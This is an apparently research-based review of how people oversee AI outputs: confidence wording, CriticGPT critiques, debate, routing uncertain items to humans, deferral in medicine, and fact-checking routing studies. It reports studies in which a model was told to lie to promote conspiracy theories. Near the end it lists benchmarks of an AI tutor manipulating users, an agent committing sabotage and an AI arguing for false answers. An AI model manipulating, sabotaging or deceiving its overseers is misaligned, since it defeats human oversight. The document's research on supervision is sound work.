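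An AI can also say how sure it is, which should help raters decide where to look more closely, but the wording strongly affects how much people rely on the answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases. They did so 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's". Every figure is a multiple of 4%, so each phrase probably had only about 25 judgements. Still, the difference between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" suggests that words are an imprecise way to tell raters how likely an answer is to be right.

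In an experiment with 404 crowd workers, people were more accurate when the AI sometimes said "I'm not sure" than when it never expressed uncertainty, but they were no more accurate than people without the AI. The workers answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. The AI was right on four of the questions. People who saw its answers with no expression of uncertainty were right 64% of the time. Accuracy was 73% when half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". It was 68% with more impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", which was not a significant improvement over 64%. People without the AI scored 74%, and nearly all of them searched the web.

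In this experiment, the researchers chose at random which of the AI's answers would sound uncertain, so the uncertainty carried no information about which answers were wrong. People's accuracy probably improved because the AI was right only half the time, so almost anything that made them rely on it less would have helped. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, the same random expressions of uncertainty would probably have made people less accurate. To help people who work with a strong AI, its stated uncertainty has to be better calibrated, rather than just worded differently, so that it is higher on the answers that are wrong.

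### Written critiques

Researchers have also developed forms of help specifically for overseeing AI, such as critiques, in which a model points out possible problems in an output. Critiques should be useful when confirming a problem is easier than finding it. For example, a programmer might overlook a security hole but recognize it once a critique points to the line.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested critiques from CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that OpenAI trained to find errors in code. They needed code with known errors, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors also had to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this. Contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and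 the researchers trained CriticGPT to write the kind of critique that was rated highly.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without AI help. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and also because they sometimes didn't know the relevant libraries. On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the AI's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

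In the team condition, contractors edited a critique written by CriticGPT. The teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors alone and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone. However, they caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT alone.

The contractors' edits suggest why. They often kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own. Deleting a comment can remove a false report of a bug, but it sometimes removes a correct one, and it can't reveal a bug that CriticGPT missed. The team could catch more bugs than CriticGPT only if the contractors found the ones it missed, and they were much worse than CriticGPT at finding bugs by themselves.

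Whether this counts as complementarity depends on how performance is scored. The human-AI teams had little or no advantage over the AI alone in the number of bugs caught. But longer critiques that catch more real bugs also report more bugs that don't exist, and McAleese and colleagues argue that the teams balanced the two better than any model alone. This is a gain if false claims waste developers' time or make them less accurate.

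The study also did not test whether raters judged code more accurately after reading the critiques. It measured the quality of the critiques. Both test sets consisted of code with known bugs, so the study could not measure how often an invented bug would lead a rater to reject good code. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that invented bugs could cause mistakes that people would otherwise have avoided. To tell whether critiques increase raters' sensitivity or just make them more suspicious, a study would also need to include code with no bugs and count false alarms.

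### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. Each system is meant to expose the other's errors, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. Each also faces criticism itself, unlike an AI that only critiques an answer.

Si and colleagues tested a simple version by asking GPT-3.5 to argue both that a claim was true and that it was false. Showing workers both arguments raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where GPT-3.5's ordinary explanation had been wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims where that explanation had been right. In both cases, the second argument made workers less likely to follow the AI. They mostly chose whichever argument seemed more convincing, and GPT-3.5 could invent convincing evidence for the wrong side. For example, it supported a false claim about a baseball manager by repeating the claim's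 wrong ranking.

Several studies have tested debate on questions about long stories. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a story to write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not make judges who had not read the whole story more accurate, but extracts that people had chosen from the story did. A follow-up with a second round of arguments also found no benefit.

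Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judges could read only the short quotations from the story that the human debaters chose to reveal. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% of the time after hearing from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% of the time with neither the story nor a debate.

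The studies differ in several ways, including the debaters' skill and the length of the debates, but whether judges can read the story is probably important. If they can, arguments may add little except persuasion. If they can't, a debate also gives them evidence, since each side has a reason to quote the passages that the other leaves out. Parrish and colleagues' finding that extracts helped supports this explanation. Debate may therefore have helped judges in the later studies partly by showing them parts of the text, and a good search tool might provide some of the same benefit.

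Without an opponent, an AI's arguments can mislead people about as easily as they inform them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each talked with a recent language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It could substantially change people's average belief in either direction, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People rated the model as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy theory.

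Later corrections reversed the false persuasion, which is some reason to think that a rebuttal helps. But the participants in that study weren't judging a debate, and nobody argued with the model while it tried to persuade them.

The debate studies also don't establish complementarity, because they compare judges who saw a debate with judges who had no help or a single adviser, not with the AI's accuracy when asked directly. A strong model that has read the story might answer more accurately than a judge who has seen only the debate. Debate would then be useful mainly when the developer can't trust the model to answer honestly.

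It is also unclear whether debate helps when the rater can see all the material but doesn't understand it. Quoting a line from a long proof won't give a rater the skill to follow the proof, though debaters might still help by narrowing their disagreement to one step that the rater can check. McAleese and colleagues describe the story experiments as a "toy setting" that was valuable early on, and they chose to study code because oversight methods now have to work on more realistic tasks.

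## Which items should people judge, and which should be left to the AI?

Routing sends some items to people and leaves the rest to the AI. It can improve on a strong AI, but only if the developer can find items that people judge more accurately than the AI does.

### How routing works

The developer first needs a confidence score for each of the AI's ratings. The simplest method is to ask the model how likely its rating is to be right. This takes little compute, but the scores don't help the developer choose which items people should judge if the model gives almost every rating a score of 90%.

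Another way is to ask the model the same question ten times and count how often it gives its most common answer. This measures consistency, so a model with a firm misconception will look certain because it gives the same wrong answer every time. Semantic entropy extends the idea to free text, where "in 1889" and "the year was 1889" count as the same answer. The developer groups the answers by meaning and computes

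entropy = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers that split 7, 2 and 1 have an entropy of 0.80, and ten that all mean the same have an entropy of 0. When a model only has to choose between "accurate" and "inaccurate", there is nothing to group, and entropy ranks items in the same order as simple agreement.

Developers can also measure a model's confidence using the probabilities it assigns to text. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, had language models distinguish real summaries of neuroscience papers from versions with altered results. Each model chose the version it rated as more probable, and the size of the difference served as its confidence. Three versions of Llama 2, an old model from Meta, were more accurate when the difference was larger.

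The second step is to calibrate the scores using a separate set of items that have reference labels. If the model gives 400 of these items a score of 95% and gets 320 right, the developer treats a score of 95% as an 80% chance of being right. This lets the developer compare the AI's accuracy with people's. If calibration preserves the order of the scores, it doesn't change which items are the least certain 10%.

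To make that comparison, people rate a sample of items from the whole range of scores. The developer sets the threshold at the score below which people are more accurate than the AI, and tests the result on held-out items. Once the router is running, people rate only the routed items, so the developer no longer learns how accurate they would be on the others. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) notes that, in general, the errors of experts who weren't consulted usually remain unknown. Sending people a small random sample of the items the AI is confident about would help fill this gap, and could also reveal new kinds of mistakes that the AI makes confidently.

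### How much can routing gain?

Let r be the share of items routed to people, H people's accuracy on those items and A the AI's accuracy on the same items. Let K be the AI's accuracy on the items it keeps. Then

accuracy of the AI alone = (1 − r)K + rA

accuracy with routing = (1 − r)K + rH

gain = r(H − A).

If people rate 10% of the items and get 70% of those right, where the AI would get 55%, overall accuracy rises by 0.10 × 0.15, or 1.5 percentage points. Out of 1,000 items, people rate 100 and get 70 right, 15 more than the AI would have. Each additional correct answer therefore takes about seven human ratings.

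The AI's overall accuracy doesn't appear in the formula, so people can be much worse than the AI on average and still add something. But the gain is usually small. With two possible answers, if the AI is right less than half the time on some group of items, the developer can improve it by reversing its answers there. A is therefore unlikely to be much below 50%, so even perfect raters could add only about five points by rating 10% of the items.

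Routing more items to people also brings diminishing returns, because the AI is more confident on each additional batch and usually more accurate. If people were right on 75% of the next 10% of items and the AI on 72%, the same amount of human work would add only 0.3 points to the team's accuracy. The gain is largest when the threshold is set at the score where people and the AI are equally accurate, and routing more items than that makes the team less accurate.

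### Hard for the AI or hard for everyone

Calibration alone doesn't make routing work. Suppose an AI has 55% confidence in its answers on the routed items and gets 55% of them right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but sending those items to people doesn't improve accuracy if they are also right 55% of the time. The AI's confidence is often low on items that are hard for everyone, such as blurred photos or ambiguous sentences.

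Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, describes a related result by Donahue and colleagues. They divided cases into types and assumed that the team's error rate on each type lies between the human's and the AI's. Under that assumption, complementarity is impossible if either the human or the AI is at least as accurate as the other on every type. A strong AI could easily be at least as accurate as untrained crowd workers on every type of technical question.

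Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied a wildlife conservation task in which an AI decided whether photos from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. A router sent people the photos whose AI scores fell within a range chosen to maximize team accuracy on past data, with a limit on how many photos people had to check. People received about 1% of the photos. The AI was right on 97.8% of the photos it kept and 57.7% of those it passed on, so its scores were a very good guide to which photos were hard for it.

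But the same photos were also difficult for people. Crowd workers who judged a sample of them without seeing the AI's answer were right on 66.3% of the photos the AI had got right and 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is close to guessing. Even if people had been ten points more accurate than the AI on the routed photos, routing 1% of photos would have added only 0.1 points to the team's accuracy.

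### Selective prediction and learning to defer

In selective prediction, which Bondi and colleagues trace to Chow's 1970 work, an AI answers only when it is confident enough. Researchers judge the AI by its accuracy on the questions it answers and by how often it abstains. Neither measure depends on who handles the remaining questions or how well they do it.

Learning to defer takes the other decision-maker into account. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) treats "defer" as one more answer the AI can give. The cost of deferring is α if the expert is wrong and 0 if the expert is right, plus a fixed cost β for asking. If α is 1 and a mistake by the AI also costs 1, the best rule is to defer when

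(expert's chance of being right) − (AI's chance of being right) > β.

If a person is 70% likely to be right on each of two items, and the AI is 55% likely to be right on the first and 67% on the second, a router with β at 0.05 sends the person only the first. A rule based only on the AI's confidence might send both or neither.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) compared models that learn to defer with models that reject cases because of their own uncertainty, using three types of decision-maker. The models that learned to defer were more accurate at each deferral rate. The best of them also beat both the decision-maker and an ordinary classifier, because they had adapted to the decision-maker's strengths and weaknesses.

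The best rule is hard to learn because standard training methods need a loss that changes smoothly, but the number of mistakes changes in jumps. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proposes a smooth substitute that is "consistent", meaning that minimizing it leads to the best rule given enough data and a flexible enough model. The method uses examples of the expert's decisions to train a classifier and a rejector, which decides when to defer to the expert. Training them together lets the classifier concentrate on cases that the expert finds hard.

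A developer who uses a large language model as a rater will often prefer to leave the model unchanged and train a separate router. Recent theory also allows for several experts. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, each expert can be a person or another model and has its own fee. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) suggests, as future work, passing a language model's uncertain answers to more specialized models. These papers help define the routing problem, but they don't show how much people would add to a current language model.

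### Deferral in medicine

Medical researchers have tested routers on large sets of past cases. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe CoDoC, a router that needs only a diagnostic AI's score and leaves the AI unchanged. It uses past cases with known outcomes to estimate how accurate the clinicians and the AI are at each score, and it defers to the clinicians where they do better. A separate setting controls how it weighs catching disease against avoiding false alarms.

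Dvijotham and colleagues found that the simpler method of trying many thresholds and keeping the best works poorly when few patients have the disease, because many different thresholds fit the data equally well and some fail on new cases. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. For breast cancer screening in the UK, the researchers fitted the router on 12,169 cases, including only 243 cancers. They chose the amount of smoothing on about 48,600 other cases and tested the result once, on 25,856 women.

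| | Cancers detected | Women without cancer correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to detect more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

The first CoDoC setting improved on both the readers and the AI. By these figures, it produced about a fifth fewer false alarms than the readers alone, although the paper's abstract says 25%. The abstract also reports a 66% reduction in clinicians' workload. The second setting detected more cancers but raised the false-alarm rate from 3.9% to 4.9%. The researchers count this as no worse than the readers because they allowed a margin of five percentage points, which is very generous for an original rate below 4%.

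The readers were better than the AI in this test, unlike most raters of AI outputs. The tuberculosis results are closer to the rating problem because the AI systems were slightly better than the clinicians. CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of the five commercial systems. For the other two, the researchers showed that no deferral rule based on the AI's score could have produced a significant improvement. A developer can run the same check on past ratings before building a router.

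Other medical studies suggest that deferral can save work. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) reports that a system for grading liver scarring needed a radiologist in 73.7% to 92.0% fewer cases. The radiologists were better at recognizing cirrhosis and the AI at recognizing early scarring, a difference a router can use to assign cases. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) added an estimate of the AI's uncertainty to learned deferral. For one lung condition, the system then deferred 36% of patients instead of 69%, with the same F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

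### Telling people that the AI has deferred

Dvijotham and colleagues used decisions that clinicians had made without CoDoC. Applying the results to a working system assumes that people judge a case the same way when they know an AI has passed it to them.

Bondi and colleagues tested this assumption with 198 crowd workers, who each judged 80 of the photos the AI had deferred. Workers saw no message with some photos, and with others they were told that the AI had deferred, what it had predicted, or both. They were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the AI had deferred. The researchers suspect that this message made people expect a difficult photo and concentrate harder.

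Showing the AI's prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. When the prediction was wrong and appeared without a deferral message, people were right only 41.9% of the time. These results are a reason to hide the AI's answer on items routed to people, though the researchers doubt the exact pattern will hold for other tasks.

The gain from the deferral message may be smaller in practice. Each worker saw some photos with the message and some without, so they may have paid more attention to the photos with the message and less to the others. In a real queue, the AI would have deferred every item, so the message would no longer distinguish the difficult ones.

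Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* that deferral can also make people miss more problems. They asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with breathing failure, which had three possible causes that could occur together. The AI gave a separate prediction for each cause. One group saw all the predictions. For the other group, the system withheld the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you".

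The table shows results for the predictions that the system withheld or would have withheld.

| | Treatment decisions correct | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI's predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the additional unneeded treatments but not the additional missed treatments. The clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed that it wasn't. Cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the difference from the "no AI" row.

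The workers in Bondi and colleagues' study made one judgement per photo, whereas these clinicians saw predictions for some causes but not others. A similar problem could arise if an AI checks the claims in a long answer and leaves the uncertain ones blank, because raters might assume that the blank claims are fine. Routing the whole answer, or asking for an explicit judgement on every blank claim, might reduce this risk.

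### Using both ratings instead of choosing one

Instead of routing, a developer can collect a human and an AI rating for every item and average them. Ferrario proves that, for numerical scores, averaging can beat the ceiling set by choosing the better score every time. For example, if the right score is 6, the AI gives 8 and a person gives 5, the average of 6.5 is closer than either.

When the AI and a person disagree on a yes-or-no rating, averaging their probabilities selects one of their two answers. If the AI gives a 60% chance that a sentence is accurate and the person gives 20%, the average is 40%, so the final rating is "no", as the person judged. The ceiling still applies, but this method uses the person's confidence as well as the AI's.

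Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, developed a more careful way to combine ratings. Their model learns how reliable the person's and the AI's confidence are, and how strongly the two are correlated. It then calculates the most likely label. In simplified notation, let h and m be how well the person and the AI tell the right label from wrong ones, much like d′ in signal detection, and let ρ be the correlation between their scores. The ability T of the pair is then given by

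T² = (h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²).

Subtracting m² gives the improvement over the AI alone:

T² − m² = (h − ρm)² / (1 − ρ²).

This is never negative, so an ideal combination can't do worse than the AI alone. But the person adds nothing when h = ρm. For example, with a correlation of 0.4, a person with 40% of the AI's ability adds nothing, while one with 80% raises the pair's ability about 9% above the AI's. In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights, and poor estimates can make the pair worse than the AI alone.

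Steyvers and colleagues use a stricter test than the earlier definition of complementarity. The human-AI pair has to beat both a pair of people and a pair of AIs. They tested the model on distorted photos with 145 people and five image classifiers. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, but about 0.7 between two people or two classifiers. Human-AI pairs often passed this test, but only when the person and the AI were about equally good. With the correlations the researchers used for their predictions, the formula implies that a person needs about 72% of the AI's ability to be a better partner than a second AI. If the person's scores were unrelated to the AI's, 41% would be enough.

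When the AI's confidence was already available, asking people for theirs as well raised the pairs' accuracy on the most distorted photos from 70.7% to 72.2%.

Yáñez and colleagues used a simpler method, logistic regression, which weights each team member's confidence and adds up the results. On the neuroscience task, adding people's judgements improved every combination of Llama 2 models, although the models were slightly more accurate than the people. Without the confidence scores, teams that included a person no longer reliably beat teams of models. The researchers chose questions and models to keep the gap between people and AI small, and they expect people to contribute less when the AI is much stronger.

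The main disadvantage of combining ratings is that people must rate every item. For 1,000 items, that means 1,000 human ratings, compared with 100 if the developer routes 10% of the items to people. A compromise is to combine the two ratings only on the routed items. However, the AI's rating probably adds little there if the AI is right on 55% of those items and people are right on 70%. The best weights are about 0.20 for the AI and 0.85 for the person, so the AI would change the outcome only when the person was very unsure.

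### Could a second AI replace the person?

A developer could also send uncertain items to another model, which would be cheaper than paying a person. This works only if the second model makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on 14,042 questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

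Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the reference labels. If a label is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right answer and the benchmark will count that answer as a shared error. This could also explain part of the increase in agreement among more accurate models.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Giving weaker models an equal vote probably explains some of the shortfall. But if 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

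Agreement between several AI raters is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears, and a router that treats agreement as confidence may leave items with the AI when all the raters share the same misconception. Kim and colleagues also found that models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one. They recommend using reference labels to correct the error estimates for each pair of judge and rated model.

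## What happened when routing and AI help were tested together?

Routing changes which kind of help is useful, because it sends people the items on which the AI is least sure, and the AI helping them is often wrong on those items. Two studies have tested routing and rater assistance together. In the fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues found that routing gave better results than the AI alone, and that showing evidence to the people who rated the routed items improved the results further. Without routing, people with AI help did not beat the AI. Xu and colleagues tried the same approach on a much wider range of questions and gained almost nothing. Rishub Jain led both studies, so the second is not an independent check of the first.

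### Routing in the fact-checking study

The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and their majority rating became the reference label.

Jain and colleagues built the AI rater by training Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on step-by-step fact-checks written by people. The model splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects word-for-word quotations as evidence and explains whether each claim is accurate. It then rates the sentence as accurate only if every claim in it is.

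The researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence and kept the runs that followed the required format, about 33 on average. They used the majority rating among those runs as the AI's answer and the share of runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence.

People rated the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, and the AI rated the rest.

| Who rated | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
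|---|---|
| People only (majority vote) | 80.6% |
| AI only | 87.7% |
| AI, with people on the 280 routed sentences | 89.3% |
| AI, with people who saw evidence on the 280 routed sentences | 91.3% |

Routing was significantly better than the AI alone (p = 0.012), and adding evidence was significantly better than routing without it (p = 0.001).

These totals agree with the results on the routed sentences, which made up 14.6% of the set. On those sentences, the unassisted majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, a difference of about 30 correct answers, or 1.6 percentage points on the whole set. With evidence, the majority was right 84.5% of the time, about 67 more correct answers than the AI, or 3.5 points on the whole set.

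The 67 additional correct answers would take about 95 hours of rating, or nearly an hour and a half each. This assumes that five people rate each routed sentence, for a total of 1,400 ratings, and that they work as fast as the raters who saw evidence, who completed about 15 ratings an hour.

### Ten versions of the screen

Jain and colleagues divided their Prolific raters into ten groups of about 72 people to find out which kind of help worked best. One group had no AI help, one saw the AI's search results, and another saw those results plus the evidence, meaning quotations the AI had selected and links to their sources.

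Six groups saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning, its judgements and its confidence. These included the overall judgement alone, the judgement with a confidence score, and nearly everything the AI had produced. The last group saw a simple debate, with one AI-written argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate.

The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 routed sentences. The researchers did not report every figure, so some cells give the result in words. The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

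| Help shown | All routed sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and judgements | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| The same, with confidence | No clear change | 84% | Significantly worse |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

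Evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy on the routed sentences as a whole (p = 0.023). It raised accuracy when the AI was right and did not detectably lower it when the AI was wrong. However, the estimate for cases where the AI was wrong is imprecise, and a loss of five points is also compatible with the data.

The fuller displays helped more than evidence alone when the AI was right, but caused clear over-reliance when it was wrong. When the screen showed the AI's reasoning and judgements, raters' accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong fell from about three in five to less than half. The tutorial had told them that the assistant made mistakes and that they should be critical of it, and the screen repeated the warning.

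Raters still followed the AI too often when they were shown its confidence, even though that confidence was never above 62% on these sentences. Showing the AI's overall judgement and confidence without any reasoning also made raters less accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong (p = 0.042). Showing the judgement alone had no significant effect on those sentences.

Raters who saw a debate were about as accurate as unassisted raters, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that these raters may have ignored the help. The debate display had twice as much text as the next longest one, and nobody had trained the model to argue for both sides. The result is therefore weak evidence against debate in general.

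All forms of help made raters slower. They took longest with search results alone, perhaps because they had to read through the results to find what mattered. Search results alone did not significantly improve accuracy, so the AI's selection of quotations may have been useful in itself.

### Why evidence suits the routed items

The figures above suggest why the best help for routed items might differ from the best help for all items. If we apply the earlier calculation for sources and explanations to these displays, evidence comes out ahead of the fuller display on any group of sentences where the AI is right less than about 74% of the time.

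Above that, raters would do better with the fuller display, but from about 76% the AI alone would beat raters with either display. The fuller display is therefore the best choice only in a very narrow range.

By the same calculation, unassisted raters are more accurate than the AI on items where it is right less than 68% of the time, and evidence raises that threshold to 76%. A developer who gives raters evidence might therefore also gain by routing a few more items to them.

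Jain and colleagues looked for such effects in a later set of experiments. The best confidence cut-off varied little between displays and was never above 0.75. They also tried showing different kinds of help at different confidence levels, but this was no more accurate than using one kind throughout. Both results fit the calculation, although it assumes that raters react the same way to easy and difficult sentences, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

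A developer who tested the displays on a random sample of all sentences could easily have chosen the wrong one. The AI would have been right on most of that sample, so the display that made raters follow the AI most closely would have looked best.

### Bonuses and practice

In the maze experiments described earlier, higher pay for correct answers reduced over-reliance. Jain and colleagues tested whether a bonus would do the same here, offering raters an amount equal to their hourly rate. To earn it, a rater had to complete at least six ratings and get at least 80% of them right.

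The bonus did not significantly change overall accuracy on the routed sentences. Unassisted raters went from 67.3% to 68.9%, and raters with evidence went from 73.3% to 72.4%. With the bonus, raters with evidence were no longer significantly more accurate than unassisted raters (p = 0.348), and raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgements relied on its errors as much as before. The only sign of a benefit was that unassisted raters did better on sentences the AI had got wrong, scoring 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without it, a barely significant difference (p = 0.049).

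The target may have been too difficult to motivate people. Someone who is right 70% of the time has about a 42% chance of scoring at least 80% on six ratings, but only an 11% chance on 36, roughly the average number per person in the main experiment. The scheme therefore rewarded a typical rater for stopping early. Paying for each correct answer, as in the maze experiments, avoids this problem.

Practice had a much larger effect than bonuses. In a later wave, Jain and colleagues repeated four of the conditions on all 1,918 sentences, with about 471 people in each. Many of these raters had already done the task or other fact-checking work. Individual accuracy without help was 82.7%, compared with 75.1% in the first wave. On the routed sentences it was 74.1%, compared with 67.3% in the ten-group experiment.

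Evidence no longer made a significant difference to these raters' accuracy. The fullest display, which included the AI's reasoning, judgements and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the routed sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). Routing still worked. With majority votes used for the routed sentences, accuracy on the whole set was 90.3% without help, 90.5% with evidence and 88.9% with the fullest display.

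Jain and colleagues conclude that complementarity is a "moving target", because help that benefits new raters can become useless or harmful as they improve. Practice is a plausible explanation, since an experienced fact-checker may find good evidence without help and so gain little from the AI's selection. But the researchers did not follow a fixed group of raters over time. If less accurate raters were less likely to come back, average accuracy would have risen even if nobody had improved.

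Either way, a display that a developer tested on newcomers may not suit the experienced raters who choose to stay, and they are the people most likely to do this work in a permanent team.

### How far to trust the 91.3%

The headline accuracy of 91.3% combines the effects of evidence and experience. To collect enough ratings for a majority vote, Jain and colleagues ran the evidence condition again and opened it to everyone who had taken part before. They compared the result with unassisted ratings from the first wave, when raters had less practice. They acknowledge that practice could partly explain the high accuracy.

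Routing without AI help reached 90.3% in the later wave, one point higher than in the first wave, so perhaps half of the two-point gain attributed to evidence came from experience. This is only a rough estimate, because raters in the later wave had still more practice and there were fewer ratings per sentence.

The ten-group experiment gives a better estimate of the effect of evidence, because the groups worked at the same time and did not overlap. In that experiment, evidence raised individual accuracy by six points, which adds about 0.9 points across the whole set, on top of the gain from routing.

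Even this estimate comes from one of nine comparisons between a form of help and no help. A simple correction for multiple comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.006, and the p-value for evidence was 0.023. Jain and colleagues report no such correction. If none of the nine forms of help had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one p-value that low.

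The finding that raters over-relied on the fuller displays has stronger support, with p-values below 0.001. The benefit of showing raters evidence is more believable because earlier experiments with Wikipedia passages and linked sources found a similar pattern, but it is still less certain than the harm from showing them everything.

The measured gain from routing may also be too high because the researchers chose the 0.62 cut-off using the test sentences. New human ratings in the later waves again beat the AI on the 280 sentences, so luck in the first set of ratings can't explain the whole gain. But the AI's answers were the same in every wave, so if it happened to do unusually badly on these sentences, the gain would look too large each time. With 280 sentences, the AI's 60.5% has a margin of error of about six points in either direction.

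Two inconsistencies in the published figures matter less. A caption gives unassisted accuracy in the ten-group experiment as 69.3%, but the text gives 67.3%. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because unassisted accuracy was 71.3% where the AI was right and 61.5% where it was wrong, which averages out to about 67.4%. With the higher baseline, the gain from evidence would be only four points. An appendix also gives the first wave's majority accuracy as 84.7% instead of 80.6%. With either figure, the AI was more accurate than the people, and routing was more accurate than both.

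### The same approach on nine kinds of question

Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether these gains would carry over to other kinds of oversight. They used 1,886 questions from nine sources and raters with experience evaluating AI. They excluded SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, from the routing experiments because the AI was already right on it 98.3% of the time.

GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and gave a confidence score each time. The researchers took its most common answer and averaged the confidence scores for that answer. The human answer to each question was the majority vote of three raters. The raters could use the web and other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely only on AI, so they may have scored higher than people working without AI would have.

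Unlike in the fact-checking study, the researchers used 40% of the questions to calibrate confidence and set thresholds, and tested on the other 60%. The table shows the results on those 952 questions, along with the ceiling for each source.

| Source | Questions | People | AI | Routing | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (facts to look up online) | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 92.8% |
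| QuALITY (comprehension of long stories) | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 89.4% |
| BIG-Bench (reasoning puzzles) | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% | 68.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (specialist knowledge) | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% | 25.0% |
| Hidden Agenda (an AI tutor manipulating a user) | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
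| SHADE-Arena (sabotage by an AI agent) | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% | 79.7% |
| Web of Lies (an AI arguing for false answers) | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| All | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | 77.8% |

The overall gain of 0.4 points amounts to four questions, three from FACTS Search and one from GPQA Diamond. It is also the best result among those of several routing rules. Xu and colleagues estimate the study's power at 5.4%, so a study of this size would detect a true gain of 0.4 points only about one time in 18. They had planned for at least 1,500 questions, based on the gain in the fact-checking study, but fewer were left for the test.

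A larger study might show that the gain is real, but would not make it useful. Routing gained so little of the nine points between the AI's score and the ceiling because the router sent people only nine of the 85 questions that they got right and the AI got wrong.

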